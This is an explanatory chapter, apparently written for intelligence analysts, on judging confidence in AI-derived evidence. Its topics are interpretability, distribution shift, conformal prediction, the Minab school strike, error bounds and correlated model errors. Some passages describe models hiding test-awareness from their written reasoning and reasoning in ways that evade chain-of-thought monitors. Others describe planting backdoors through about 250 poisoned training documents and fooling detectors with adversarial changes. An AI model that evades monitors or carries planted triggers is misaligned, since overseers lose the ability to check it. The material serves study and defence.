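Interpretability research offers an alternative to reading a model's prose by examining its internal activity. Progress there would weaken the case for treating opacity as permanent, but one of the leading groups has changed its aims. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind described their team's similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

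The question is urgent partly because models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect the trend to continue. In their experiments at OpenAI, better initial training and some design changes improved models' ability to reason without writing, and later stages of training could increase models' control over what they wrote. Both abilities are imperfect indicators, but they suggest an agency should not assume that next year's model will explain itself better than this year's.

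Researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into text than explaining it completely. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes this activity as long lists of numbers that the model computes between receiving words and producing them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn such a list into a description and another to rebuild the list from the description alone. The reward was larger when the rebuilt list was closer to the original, and a description that left out important information would make the list harder to rebuild.

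When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although it had not written this down. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods, which was necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this type on its deployed models, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

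Other methods can produce convincing explanations where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found apparent brain responses. Several popular interpretability methods can likewise give plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose weights are random. An agency could therefore test a tool on an untrained version of its launcher detector. If the tool's explanations are as persuasive as those it gives for the real detector, they should not raise anyone's confidence.

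Some researchers are more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that people can now understand most neurons, the individual units of a network, in models with up to trillions of parameters. In a well-known early example that seemed to show the opposite, one neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames ordinary design problems and weak tools for much of the confusion. After standard design improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer of that type of network were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

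If this working hypothesis holds up, it could help imagery analysts first, since their detectors are often networks of a similar type. They would still need to work out from individual neurons why the detector flagged a particular clearing, and they would need access to the detector's internal numbers, which a company that sells only the flags may refuse to provide. If a tool indicated that the detector had responded to the outline of a launcher and not to the nearby base, the analyst would have to ask how often the tool had been right when tested on detectors whose workings the testers already knew.

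## When the case differs from the training data

Office B's 98 checked flags may be a poor guide to a new image because of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it now processes. This shift can greatly reduce a model's accuracy without reducing its scores, so an analyst who sees only the output may have no warning.

### Three forms of shift

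The inputs can change. Developers might train a launcher detector on summer pictures of deserts, and an agency might then use it to search a snowy forest. The same vehicles still count as launchers, but nothing in the training data looked like these pictures. Researchers call this covariate shift.

The target can become more or less common, which is called label shift. If Sylvania drives its launchers out of their sheds before an attack, one image in 20 might contain a launcher instead of one in 200. Each launcher would look the same as before, but the share of alerts that are right would rise from 19% to 71%. An analyst who relied on the old figure would underestimate the danger.

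The signs can also change their meaning, which is called concept shift. A ship that switches off its position signal may be hiding a visit to a port under sanctions. When merchant ships come under missile fire, honest captains switch off their signals too. The gap in the signal looks the same in the data but is now much weaker evidence of smuggling.

If x is the input and y is the correct answer, covariate shift changes P(x), the mix of inputs, but leaves P(y | x), the chance of each answer for a given input, unchanged. Label shift changes P(y), how common each answer is, but leaves P(x | y), how each kind of object looks, unchanged. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes because the link between sign and target has changed. A single event can cause all three shifts, as when a winter offensive brings snow, more launchers and new habits of movement.

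The model's output may not reveal which shift has happened. Suppose the detector used to raise 493 alerts per 20,000 images and now raises about 1,330. Sylvania may have brought out more launchers, or snow may have increased the false alarms.

| | More launchers | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a launcher | 5% | 0.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 6.2% |
| Alerts per 20,000 images | about 1,330 | about 1,330 |
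| Share of alerts that are right | 71% | 7% |

If people can recognise a launcher in the pictures, they could tell the two cases apart by opening ten of the flagged images. They would find about seven launchers in the first case and usually one or none in the second. Concept shift is harder to notice because the inputs may look exactly the same as before. A navy would have to board some of the ships to find out that a gap in a ship's signal no longer means much.

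### Why the score can stay high

A classifier learns a boundary between categories, and its score depends on which side of the boundary an input falls on and how far from the boundary it is. The score doesn't measure how far the input is from the training examples. A very simple detector might separate launchers from lorries by length alone, with a boundary at 12 metres and each extra metre adding 0.5 to the difference between the two raw numbers. A launcher 16 metres long would get a score of 88%. A railway carriage 24 metres long would get 99.8%, because it is further from the lorries than any launcher is.

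Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a common type of neural network has this property. Such a network divides possible inputs into regions, and within each region its raw numbers change at a steady rate. An input moved far enough in one direction eventually stays in a single region. As it moves farther, the gap between the highest raw number and the others almost always keeps growing, so the top score approaches 100%. Real photographs rarely lie that far from the training data, so we can't use the theorem to predict a detector's score for a snowy forest. But it does show that nothing in the network's design makes the score fall as inputs become less like the training data.

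An experimental US Air Force targeting program gave high scores to wrong answers under much more ordinary conditions. Patrick Tucker reported in Defense One in December 2021 that the program had been trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said in a speech that the program was right perhaps 25% of the time but rated its answers about 90% certain. His figures were rough, but any imagery office might make the same change of angle without thinking of it as a new task.

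Correcting the scores in advance may not help. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues at Google compared several methods on increasingly blurred and distorted images. Corrections that worked on clean images did not reliably work on distorted ones. Averaging several separately trained networks generally worked best, but its calibration also worsened as the distortion increased.

Current general-purpose models were trained on far more varied data than those networks, so fewer ordinary inputs should be unfamiliar to them. But public data will contain few examples of a classified radar's output or of a weapon that Sylvania has never shown. If the company keeps its training data secret, the analyst cannot tell which inputs are new to the model.

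### Why intelligence is prone to shift

A company that trains a model to read parcel labels can collect millions of examples, and customer complaints soon reveal the model's mistakes. An intelligence agency may have only a few dozen pictures of a launcher, some from parades or exhibitions where the owner wanted people to see it. In wartime the same launcher may be under netting, covered in mud, or parked in a barn. Developers can add simulated pictures, but these depend on a guess about how Sylvania would hide a launcher.

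Earlier collection also determines which real examples exist. Satellites took pictures where analysts expected to find something, and analysts could label only the launchers they recognised. The best-hidden launchers are therefore missing from both the training set and the test set. Suppose Sylvania has 100 launchers, and the agency tests its detector on the 58 that it has already found:

| | In the open | Under netting | All launchers |
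|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers Sylvania has | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Launchers in the test set | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| Share the detector finds | 95% | 20% | 90% in the test, 65% in reality |

Nobody made a mistake in this test. The 90% result is correct for the launchers the agency knew about, but the detector would miss about a third of Sylvania's force. A larger test set collected in the same way would not correct the error.

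The true answers, which engineers call ground truth, often arrive late or never. The UN's inspectors confirmed the reactor at al-Kibar 19 years after American analysts identified it. If a government responds to a warning of invasion and no invasion happens, nobody can be sure whether the warning was wrong or the response worked. Agencies also tend to check the places a model flagged, so they learn about its false alarms but not about the launchers it missed. By the time an agency has enough answers to be useful, Sylvania may have new launchers and the agency may have a new model.

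### How far accuracy falls

The best-known public figures for a military system concern Maven, the Pentagon's AI program for analysing images and other intelligence. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data from a 2024 report, in which human analysts were right 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, with Maven's accuracy falling below 30% in bad weather. These figures do not separate missed targets from false alarms, and the software may have improved in the two years since. The drop is still large enough to be a reason not to apply the average on a snowy day, when an analyst who knew only the 60% figure would think a flag twice as reliable as it is.

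*One ruler to measure them all*, a 2025 paper by Yekyung Kim and colleagues, tested how well models find facts hidden in long texts in 26 languages. The performance gap between languages with a lot of training text and those with little widened as the texts grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. A model that handles a short message in a rare language may therefore do much worse on a long file of intercepts. The amount of training text did not fully predict performance, since the models did best in Polish, with English sixth.

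Two other results of that test matter for everyday intelligence work. Many models wrongly reported that the answer was not in the text, even in languages with plenty of training data. And when the instructions and the text were in different languages, changing the language of the instructions could change performance by up to 20%. An analyst who asks in English about a file in another language may therefore get a different result from a colleague who asks in the file's language.

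Confidence scores also become less reliable in unfamiliar cases. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues found in 2022 that multilingual models trained for a task in English were poorly calibrated when they did the same task in other languages. The problem was worst for languages with little training text and those most unlike English. A few labelled examples in the new language could improve the scores, and one linguist might be enough to supply them. The models studied were smaller than today's chatbots.

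A model's accuracy on satellite images can fall much further on one continent than the average suggests. For the WILDS collection of tests, published in 2021, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues trained a model to sort satellite images into 62 kinds of building or land use, including schools and military sites. The training images were taken before 2013. On other images from those years, the model was right about 60% of the time, and it did almost as well in its worst region. On images from 2016 onwards, its accuracy fell to 53% overall and to 32% in Africa. An analyst studying a recent picture of an African town would not have learned of this weakness from the overall figure for the later images or the regional figures for the earlier ones.

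Models can also become less accurate over time even when nobody changes them. Daniel Vela and colleagues (2022) tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets from health care, transport, finance and weather. They repeatedly trained the models on data from one period and tested them on later periods, and found that performance degraded over time in 91% of cases. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. In some cases the typical error stayed small but the worst errors grew. The models used numerical records, so the 91% figure can't be applied to image detectors or chatbots. But the different patterns suggest that an agency cannot set one expiry date for all its models, and that a good test result last spring is weak evidence that a model prone to abrupt failure still works.

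### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can add a second program that warns when an input looks unlike the training data. The simplest kind warns when the model's highest score is low. It catches many unfamiliar inputs but would miss the railway carriage, because the model gave it a score of 99.8%. Other programs compare the model's internal activity for the new image with its activity for the training images, and warn if the nearest matches are far away.

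A third approach trains a separate model to estimate how probable each image is. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019 that this can fail. They trained such models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, but the models rated photographs of house numbers as more probable than those of animals and vehicles. The house number photographs were simpler and varied less, which affected the models' estimates more than the subject did.

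Every warning program also needs a threshold. If engineers set it so that 95% of familiar images pass, a search of 20,000 familiar images will produce 1,000 warnings. An office that cannot look at 1,000 images will raise the threshold or ignore the warnings, and will then miss more of the images that are new. Many of the differences that trigger a warning are harmless, such as a slightly brighter sky. No program of this kind can detect when only the meaning has changed, because the ship's missing signal looks exactly like those in the training data.

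A warning is still useful evidence for a confidence rating, because it gives the analyst a specific reason to doubt that the track record applies. The absence of a warning is weaker evidence, and before relying on it the agency would have to know how often the program had detected the kind of change in question, such as netting or snow.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. The user chooses how often the set should include the right one, for example 90% of the time. The method needs only the model's scores and some checked cases, so it works for an opaque model. For the launcher detector it has four steps:

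1. Take 99 checked images that the developers did not use for training.
2. Give each image a strangeness value, which is 1 minus the model's score for the right category. If the model gave a real launcher a launcher score of 75%, the strangeness is 0.25.
3. Sort the 99 values from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new image, keep every category with a strangeness of 0.70 or less, which means every category with a score of at least 30%.

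If the detector gives a new image scores of 55% for launcher, 40% for lorry and 5% for empty ground, the set is "launcher or lorry". An analyst can see at once that the model has not ruled out a lorry.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. Suppose the new image and the 99 checked ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. The new image's strangeness is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the right category. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets.

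The 90% is an average over all images, as calibration is, so the sets may include the right answer less often for forest images. An agency with enough checked forest images can calculate a separate threshold for them.

Distribution shift removes the basis for the guarantee. If Sylvania starts hiding its launchers under netting, the new images no longer come from the same shuffled pile as the checked ones, and their strangeness values will tend to be higher. Suppose the detector gives the right category a score below 30% for 40% of the netted launchers. The sets then include the right answer for only 60% of them, but the software still labels its output "90%". The sets may not get larger. For the railway carriage, the simple detector would return "launcher" alone, which looks like a precise answer.

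Statisticians have found partial remedies. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee when only the mix of inputs has changed. Suppose the images show either forest or desert, and forest made up 20% of the checked images but makes up 60% of the new ones. Each checked forest image then counts three times and each desert image counts half. The agency has to know these proportions or estimate them well. It also needs checked examples of every kind of image the method will meet, because weighting can't replace missing examples. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues later derived a limit on how far coverage can fall when the data shift, but the limit depends on how different the new cases are, which the agency often does not know.

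In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed another remedy: the software makes its sets larger after each miss and smaller after each success. Over a long run, this brings the share of sets that contain the true answer back to the chosen level, even if the world keeps changing. But the software must be given the true answer after each prediction, which a shop forecasting tomorrow's sales can do and an office searching for hidden launchers usually can't.

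For intelligence, then, conformal prediction is most useful in routine work with frequent checks. A 90% guarantee should not raise confidence in a first sighting, because the analyst has no reason to believe the sighting is exchangeable with earlier cases.

### Stale data and the school in Minab

Data can become out of date even when the model and its inputs have not changed. A target database might record a building as military because an analyst correctly identified it years ago. If the building later becomes a school, any person or model that relies on the old entry will wrongly identify it as military.

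On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that at least one US missile hit the school. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. President Donald Trump has said he does not think the United States was responsible, and his administration has not directly accepted blame. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that in September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. The US government rejected the mission's report.

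Satellite images show that the school building was once part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, until a fence separated the two between 2013 and 2016. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* lists other visible changes, including the removal of watchtowers, three new public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. An analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and finds a play area on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had a website and years of online presence, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Anyone who looked could therefore have found signs of a school long before the war.

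The account of how the building became a target comes mostly from anonymous officials and other anonymous sources. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry said that the Defense Intelligence Agency's target coding still labelled the building as military when it reached Central Command, which was running the war. An official told Associated Press that an analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but that the finding never reached the people developing targets. In Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, sources say that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

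These accounts are consistent with each other, but the Pentagon has not confirmed them. It had still not released its findings by 26 November, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the case in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

Even less is known about what part any model played. The US military used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir, throughout the campaign. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar signals, images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* calls Anthropic's Claude an additional reasoning layer within Maven. But Maven's use throughout the campaign does not show that it proposed this building, raised its priority, or did more than pass on an old entry. In March, more than 120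 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times, and the public record still contains no answer.

Press accounts also disagree. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error probably came from a common human mistake and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who gave a similar account, saying that planners would have selected a fixed site like this one in advance, from a list that people had built over decades. O'Connor, however, summarises reports in which US officials blamed over-reliance on AI as well as old intelligence and ignored warnings. Neither account comes with documents that would let an outsider test it.

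Software might even have prevented the strike. Albergotti writes that if reviewers had noticed something odd, they would normally have requested a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. That comparison could have detected the new walls and entrances. It is unclear whether anyone requested one.

The case is strong evidence that stale data is dangerous, but only weak evidence about the reliability of AI. If the database entry was as officials describe, a model could have read it correctly and still produced a false target. The commander could not have learned the entry's age from the model's score. The lack of recent evidence should have kept confidence low, whatever the estimated likelihood that the building was military, because one new look at the site could have overturned that estimate.

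Speed makes such checks harder. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If only 1% of the entries behind those targets were out of date, commanders would have approved ten strikes based on old facts. The warnings Cohen describes would have been most valuable that day, but a warning in a database has no effect on a decision if the people approving targets can skip it.

The people who could learn from the true answers have had to wait for them. According to Cohen's sources, by early July the military had not ordered the usual third stage of its damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official replied that an independent investigation was meant to replace this stage, and that the two could not run at the same time. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest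 risk concerns "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without such checks, an agency cannot measure how many of its other entries are wrong.

### Questions about data coverage

Before rating confidence in a judgment that depends on a model, an analyst can ask the following questions about the data. If the supplier or the agency cannot answer one that matters, the analyst should record that in the confidence statement as a gap in the information base.

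- Which places, seasons, sensors, languages and types of target did the training and test data include, and which of these match the new case?
- How many checked cases closely resemble the new one? A record of 98 flags may contain only three from a forest in winter, and the rating should rest on those three.
- How did the checked cases enter the record? If they are the ones that earlier collection found easily, the model's success rate on hidden targets is unknown and probably lower.
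- When did someone last compare the model's output with true answers, and has the subject changed its equipment or habits since then? Deliberate attempts to fool the model are a separate danger.
- How old is the underlying information, including any database entries that the model used? The date of the model's report can be much later than the date when a person or sensor last observed the site.
- Did a program check for unfamiliar input, and had anyone tested that program on the kind of change that worries the analyst?
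- Could a new photograph, a linguist or an internet search settle the doubt before the decision? If so, the minister needs to know what the check is and how long it would take.

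## Errors that testing has not revealed

A model can have an error mode that nobody has seen, meaning a distinct way of going wrong with its own cause and conditions. This is possible even if the model made no mistakes in testing and a new image matches the tested ones in place, season, sensor and type of target. How far an error-free test record rules this out depends on how many cases people checked and how they chose them.

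### What a clean record rules out

Suppose people check 300 answers from a launcher detector and all are right. If the detector's true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. A detector with a higher error rate would get all 300 right less than one time in 20, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the error rate. When all n checked answers are right, the bound is the value of p that makes (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5%, which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

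| Checked cases, all right | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication in a procedure. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without one cannot rule out a 3% risk.

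A clean test record is weaker evidence when the error is rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows this for safety tests of AI models. Suppose an agency thinks a model's error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. By Kaur's formula, 520 trials without an error reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same trials reduce it only to 44%.

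Even an upper bound of 1% on the error rate permits up to 200 errors in a search of 20,000 images. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can behave safely throughout a small trial and still fail once it handles billions of requests.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and that the new case comes from the same mix of cases as the test. Three hundred pictures of one depot on one morning are closer to one independent trial than to 300. If the test contained no pictures of netted launchers, the bound does not apply to such pictures.

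Deliberate attempts to make the model fail can be more informative than extra routine trials. In an illustration by Kaur, a team's method of attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If the team tries the attack once and it doesn't work, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If routine testing were used to tell whether a model errs once in 1,000 cases or once in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 trials without an error to reduce the odds of the higher rate as much. An imagery office may therefore learn more by having a camouflage expert try to fool the model than by testing it on another thousand ordinary pictures.

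### Rare combinations of conditions

Testers usually vary one condition at a time. They might test the detector separately in snow, at a low sun angle and with a new camera, but not with all three together. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations. Testers would need more than 300,000 checked images to reach the 1% bound for every combination.

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured what testing can miss. They gave four small models 1,500 questions about photographs, then damaged the photographs, the wording of the questions, or both. Each question had 40 versions with one kind of damage and 400 with a combination. In one example, a model still answered "black" when only the picture was slightly blurred or only the question contained a few wrong characters, but answered "brown" when both were damaged.

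For two of the models, 26–29% of the questions that passed all 40 single tests failed under at least one combination. Even among questions that also passed the most severe combinations, 11–14% failed under a milder one. When Wan and Wang reran the failed cases, about 90% failed again, so chance variation explains little of the result.

However, fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests on those questions failed. An analyst who receives an ordinary blurred picture has little reason to worry about this kind of error. There is more reason to worry when the judgment depends on one unusual image, because testers may never have tried that combination of season, sensor and camouflage.

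Testers can choose combinations more efficiently by using earlier models' failures to decide which to test first. Testers who did this found about 80% of the vulnerable questions within 25 extra tests, compared with 65–68% when they started with the most severe damage. This suggests that different models tend to fail under the same combinations, which weakens the case for using one model to check another.

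### Deception by an adversary

The 3/n bound assumes that cases arrive without regard to the model's weaknesses, but an adversary can choose cases that exploit them. If a detector misses launchers in 1% of images and Sylvania finds out what those images have in common, it can make all its launchers look that way. The detector might then miss nearly every one, even though the agency tested it properly.

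Satellite images from August 2023 show car tyres on the wings and fuselages of Russian bombers at Engels air base. According to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, confirmed that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that recognise targets by matching images. The Defense Post quotes Moore as saying that many computer vision models would struggle to identify such an aircraft. A person looking at the same image would see a bomber with tyres on it. Moore's remarks are better evidence of why Russia used the tyres than of how often they worked.

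Other alterations are too small for a person to notice. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a photograph could make a neural network mislabel it. The altered photographs often also fooled networks the researchers had trained separately. An opponent who has a copy of a model, or of a similar one, can therefore test disguises in private until one works, which is much harder against a human photo interpreter. An agency can make this more difficult by keeping its model secret, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding the model's faults before an opponent does.

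An adversary can also plant malicious documents in a model's training data before the model is trained. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models on ordinary text mixed with a small number of such documents. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. About 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden fault in models of every size tested, although the largest had more than 20 times as much clean training text as the smallest. For the largest models, those documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

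The models behaved normally except under a condition the researchers had chosen, so ordinary tests can miss the fault. Ten thousand error-free trials would put the error rate on ordinary inputs below 0.03%, but they would not limit the error rate under a condition that none of them included.

The experiment is a limited guide to intelligence work. In the main tests, the fault made a model produce gibberish, which an analyst would notice at once. It is not clear that so few documents could make a much larger model mistranslate one verb believably. Further training on clean text also weakened the effect in a related test.

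Propaganda can enter training data without any hidden condition. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. It held 37 English-language pages from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share of the archive's billions of pages, and developers filter what they take from it. An older Meta model could reproduce a Russian state broadcaster's false story about biological laboratories almost word for word, but DFRLab could not get it to reproduce text from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before Pravda had published most of its material, so testing it could not show whether that material has had any effect.

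Another study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little sign of deliberate manipulation. In April 2025, researchers asked four popular chatbots questions based on Kremlin claims. Only 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim, compared with 33% in an earlier test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The chatbots cited Pravda sites almost only when asked about obscure details that reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers concluded that missing information was a more likely cause than planted training data. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports newer research in which chatbots still cited Russian propaganda.

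The 5% figure should not reassure an intelligence analyst much, because analysts often ask about obscure details that reliable outlets have not covered. The analyst receives the same false answer whether Russia planted the claim to influence a model or merely published it where no better source existed. If the analyst then finds the claim on a Pravda site and treats it as confirmation, they have counted the same source twice.

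### Changes of version

A model's track record applies only to the version that earned it. A supplier can change the model, its instructions or its filters without changing the product's name, and an agency that uses it over the internet may not find out. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on identifying prime numbers, and found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task over that period, so a user could not have predicted the direction of the change.

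An update can also introduce new errors while raising a model's average score. Suppose the old version of a translation model gets 90 of 100 test messages right. The new version corrects eight of the ten mistakes but gets five messages wrong that the old version got right, so its score rises to 93. Engineers call these new errors negative flips. If all five are in military orders and the agency uses the model mainly for military orders, the update has made the model worse for its purpose.

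An agency can rerun a fixed set of checked cases at regular intervals. If a change to the model breaks 2% of cases at random, a set of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. The set is much less useful for detecting a change that affects only rare combinations, and a supplier that knows its contents could tune the model to pass. Analysts also need to record which version produced each piece of evidence, and when. Otherwise nobody can tell later which judgments relied on a faulty version.

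### Chains of models

Much model-derived evidence passes through several models. One program might pick out speech in an intercepted radio call, a second transcribe it, a third translate it, a fourth summarise it with other calls, and a fifth match the summary to a known unit. If each step is right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and any error spoils the result, the final result is right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Although each step looks reliable on its own, the result has dropped from the edge of "almost certain" to "likely" on the American scale.

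The models' errors may not be independent. The chain can be right up to 95% of the time if all five models fail on the same noisy recordings, but only 75% of the time if their errors never coincide. Its accuracy can be even lower if testers measured each model on clean inputs, because a translation model that is right on 95% of accurate transcripts may do worse on transcripts that contain mistakes. However, a later model can sometimes repair an earlier error, for example by correcting a wrongly transcribed word that makes no sense.

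The last model's score usually does not account for uncertainty in the earlier steps. The transcription may mark a word as unclear, the translation may choose a likely meaning, and the summary may then state that meaning as a fact. A 95% score from the fifth model applies to the match between the summary and the unit, not to whether anyone on the radio said those words.

Errors can also affect later collection. Hughes and colleagues describe a biased model that influences what an agency collects next, so that the new data share its bias and the model gives its predictions higher scores. A detector biased towards clearings near roads might lead an agency to photograph more such clearings by satellite, and the detector's apparent success there would strengthen the bias.

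Testing the whole chain is more informative than testing each step separately. If people compare 300 final results with the original recordings and find no errors, the upper bound on the chain's error rate is 1%. If they instead test each step 300 times and find no errors, each step could still have an error rate of 1%, and a five-step chain could fail about 5% of the time.

### Errors that models share

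An office may ask a second model to check the first. This is most useful if the two make their mistakes on different cases. If the models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, then

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies a standard statistical formula for joint errors to language models that check each other. If two models each err 10% of the time on yes-or-no questions, they are both wrong 1% of the time when their errors are independent and 5.5% of the time when the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

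| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Both right | Answer is right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 81% | 98.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 85.5% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 90% |

A model that is right 90% of the time is right nine times for every error. If a second, equally accurate model agrees with it and their errors are independent, the shared answer is right 81 times for every error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that falls to about 16.

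The difference is greater in a search for something rare. In the earlier example of one launcher in 200 images, a second alert from an independent detector raised the probability of a launcher from 19% to 92%. If the two detectors' misses have a correlation of 0.5, and so do their false alarms, the second alert raises it only to 31%. An analyst who assumed independence would report "very likely" when the evidence supported "unlikely".

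### How strongly the errors of language models correlate

Language models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on another, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

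In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

These percentages cover only cases where both models are wrong, so they cannot serve as ρ in the formula. Two other studies measured correlation directly. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two replies to a user was better. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked models whether one sentence followed from another. Both papers convert the average correlation into an equivalent number of independent models, using n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

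| Models | Task | Average correlation | Equivalent independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Choosing the better reply | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | Choosing the better reply | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine models from seven families | Comparing sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The three leading models were right 91–93% of the time, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. Kohli notes that adding models soon stops helping. With an average correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

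Part of this overlap may come from the questions. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, and many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so the models may sometimes have shared a reasonable reading that the majority rejected. But people did better by the same measure, with answers equivalent to 5.8 independent votes on the main set of questions.

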